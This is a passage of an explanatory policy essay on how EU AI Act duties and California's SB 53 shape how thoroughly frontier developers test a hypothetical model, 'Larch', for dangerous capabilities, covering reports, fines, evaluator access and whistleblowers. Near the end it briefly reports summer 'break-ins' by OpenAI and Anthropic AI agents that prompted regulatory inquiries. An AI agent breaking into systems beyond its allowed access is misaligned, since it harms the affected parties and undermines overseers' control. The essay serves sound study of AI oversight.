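For each model, signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on how they tested it. The report must describe the elicitation, the resources the testers had, and all results relevant to understanding the risks. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. With enough transcripts of Larch's 31 failures, a regulator could see whether the model had no approaches left to try or had only reached the time limit.

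The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model before launch. If it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must justify the release but doesn't have to describe the elicitation, so Larch could be on sale for three weeks before the regulator learned that the team had stopped early.

After release, developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and when better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results. They must also give some independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Normally they can't delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These duties make it more likely that somebody will expose a weak test, which raises *B*.

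The Code also raises *C*. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, it has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code partly offsets this by requiring a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, so a team can't be sure that stopping at 17 will let it avoid the safeguards. But the developer chooses the margin, and the appendix gives no figure for it.

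### Fines and inspections

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, test models itself, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that a company can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that described a week of prompting as thorough fine-tuning would therefore risk a fine for the description itself.

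The European Commission's power to test models may matter most for elicitation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access to a model's weights and to everything the developer's own employees can use. With the weights, its experts could fine-tune the final version of Larch, something the developer's own team never did. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it has preliminary evidence of a breach.

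Whether a fine would change Larch's schedule depends on how likely the developer thinks a fine is. If the developer's turnover is $20bn, the maximum fine is $600m. In the stopping model, testing for four weeks instead of two has a net cost of about $1.3m, so a 0.3% chance of the full fine is enough to justify complying. If the two extra weeks fall after the planned launch, when each week costs $25m, the net cost is about $37m and the chance has to be above 6%. The law is much more likely to work on developers who plan for the 20 days before they set a launch date.

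Fines under the Act are for breaches of duty, so a developer that documents four weeks of good testing and still misses the danger may owe nothing. The developer still makes its own calculation about whether to go beyond the minimum and test for a fifth week.

The AI Office also needs people to do the checking. In 2026, before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people in the safety unit alone. They had assumed that the strictest duties would apply to some 5 to 15 companies, so 40 safety staff would mean roughly three to eight per company. That is probably enough to read the reports carefully, but not to repeat much of the testing without difficulty.

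### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for large developers. They must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must describe how the company takes account of recognised standards and best practices. None of these duties sets a minimum amount of elicitation.

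According to the California Legislature, a developer must implement its framework as well as publish it. A company that promised 20 days of fine-tuning would therefore be legally required to do it, while a promise of "appropriate" testing would require very little. The duty also covers promises to halt or add safeguards after a positive finding, so it can raise *C* for the companies that promised the most. This gives developers some reason to write vaguer frameworks.

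The effect is probably small in both directions, because lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10m to $1m, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Two more weeks of testing would cost Larch's developer $1.3m, so avoiding the fine alone would not justify the extra testing, even if the fine were certain. The bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

Lawmakers also removed risk assessments of models in internal use from the public disclosure rules, and the state receives confidential summaries. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't give outsiders justified trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Both reasons apply strongly to training curves and test transcripts.

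OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU. The framework's passages on risk analysis set no minimum testing time and don't mention fine-tuning. The AI Office is entitled to the unredacted European version, which may be more specific.

### Staff who report weak testing

Lawmakers dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections in California's law. This is a significant gap for testing because developers hire outside experts to attack their models and grade the transcripts, and some of those experts would be among the first to notice that a test had ended early.

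In the EU, the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who give authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. Another is an anonymous survey, much like the one Boeing ran, showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. The Code's drafters thought existing legal protections were too limited and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool.

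These protections work better alongside a minimum standard. An engineer at Larch's developer can't easily show that the model is dangerous when nobody has elicited its dangerous capabilities, but can easily show that the team had the final checkpoint for five working days instead of the expected 20.

### How the duties affect testing

| Duty | When it applies | Likely effect on elicitation |
|---|---|---|
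| EU: state-of-the-art elicitation, with 20 business days as a guide | Before every release | Lengthens it, if the AI Office checks |
| EU: outside evaluators | Before release, with two exceptions | Lengthens it, but low benchmark scores can help a developer avoid the duty |
| EU: report on how the developer elicited the model | Every release | Lengthens it somewhat, by exposing weak tests |
| EU: withhold the model or add safeguards | After a positive finding | Can shorten it |
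| California: publish and implement a framework | Always | Depends on what the developer promised; may encourage vagueness |
| California: protection for staff who report danger | Always | Lengthens it slightly, by making weak tests harder to hide |

The table covers only the EU and California. It omits a voluntary federal framework from 2026 and New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.

A legal duty to act on a positive finding may be worth having even if it can lead developers to test less, since the finding protects nobody if the developer can ignore it. The EU combines such a duty with a minimum testing effort, which makes more sense than either part alone because the minimum limits how much a developer can gain by avoiding the finding.

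### Enforcement in the EU so far

Weak elicitation has not yet been the deciding issue in any EU case. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. It asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright.

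The AI Office's later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the summer's break-ins by their AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found insufficient the documents the companies volunteered. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said its requests dealt with issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Of these, external evaluation is the most closely related to elicitation, though the question about it could equally concern the evaluators' access to security systems.

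In early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. The investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Understandably, the first cases concern break-ins, which have victims and dates. If the Larch team stops testing a week too soon, nothing visible happens, and the AI Office would have to find the problem in a report or by testing the model itself. Developers therefore have no precedent for estimating the chance of a fine for weak testing, and a company under release pressure may well assume it is close to zero.

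The expected investigations may also test how far the Act reaches. It exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A narrow reading would give the AI Office less say over what companies do internally before a launch. That reading would probably matter less for a claim that Larch lacks a dangerous ability, because the developer relies on that claim to put the model on the market.
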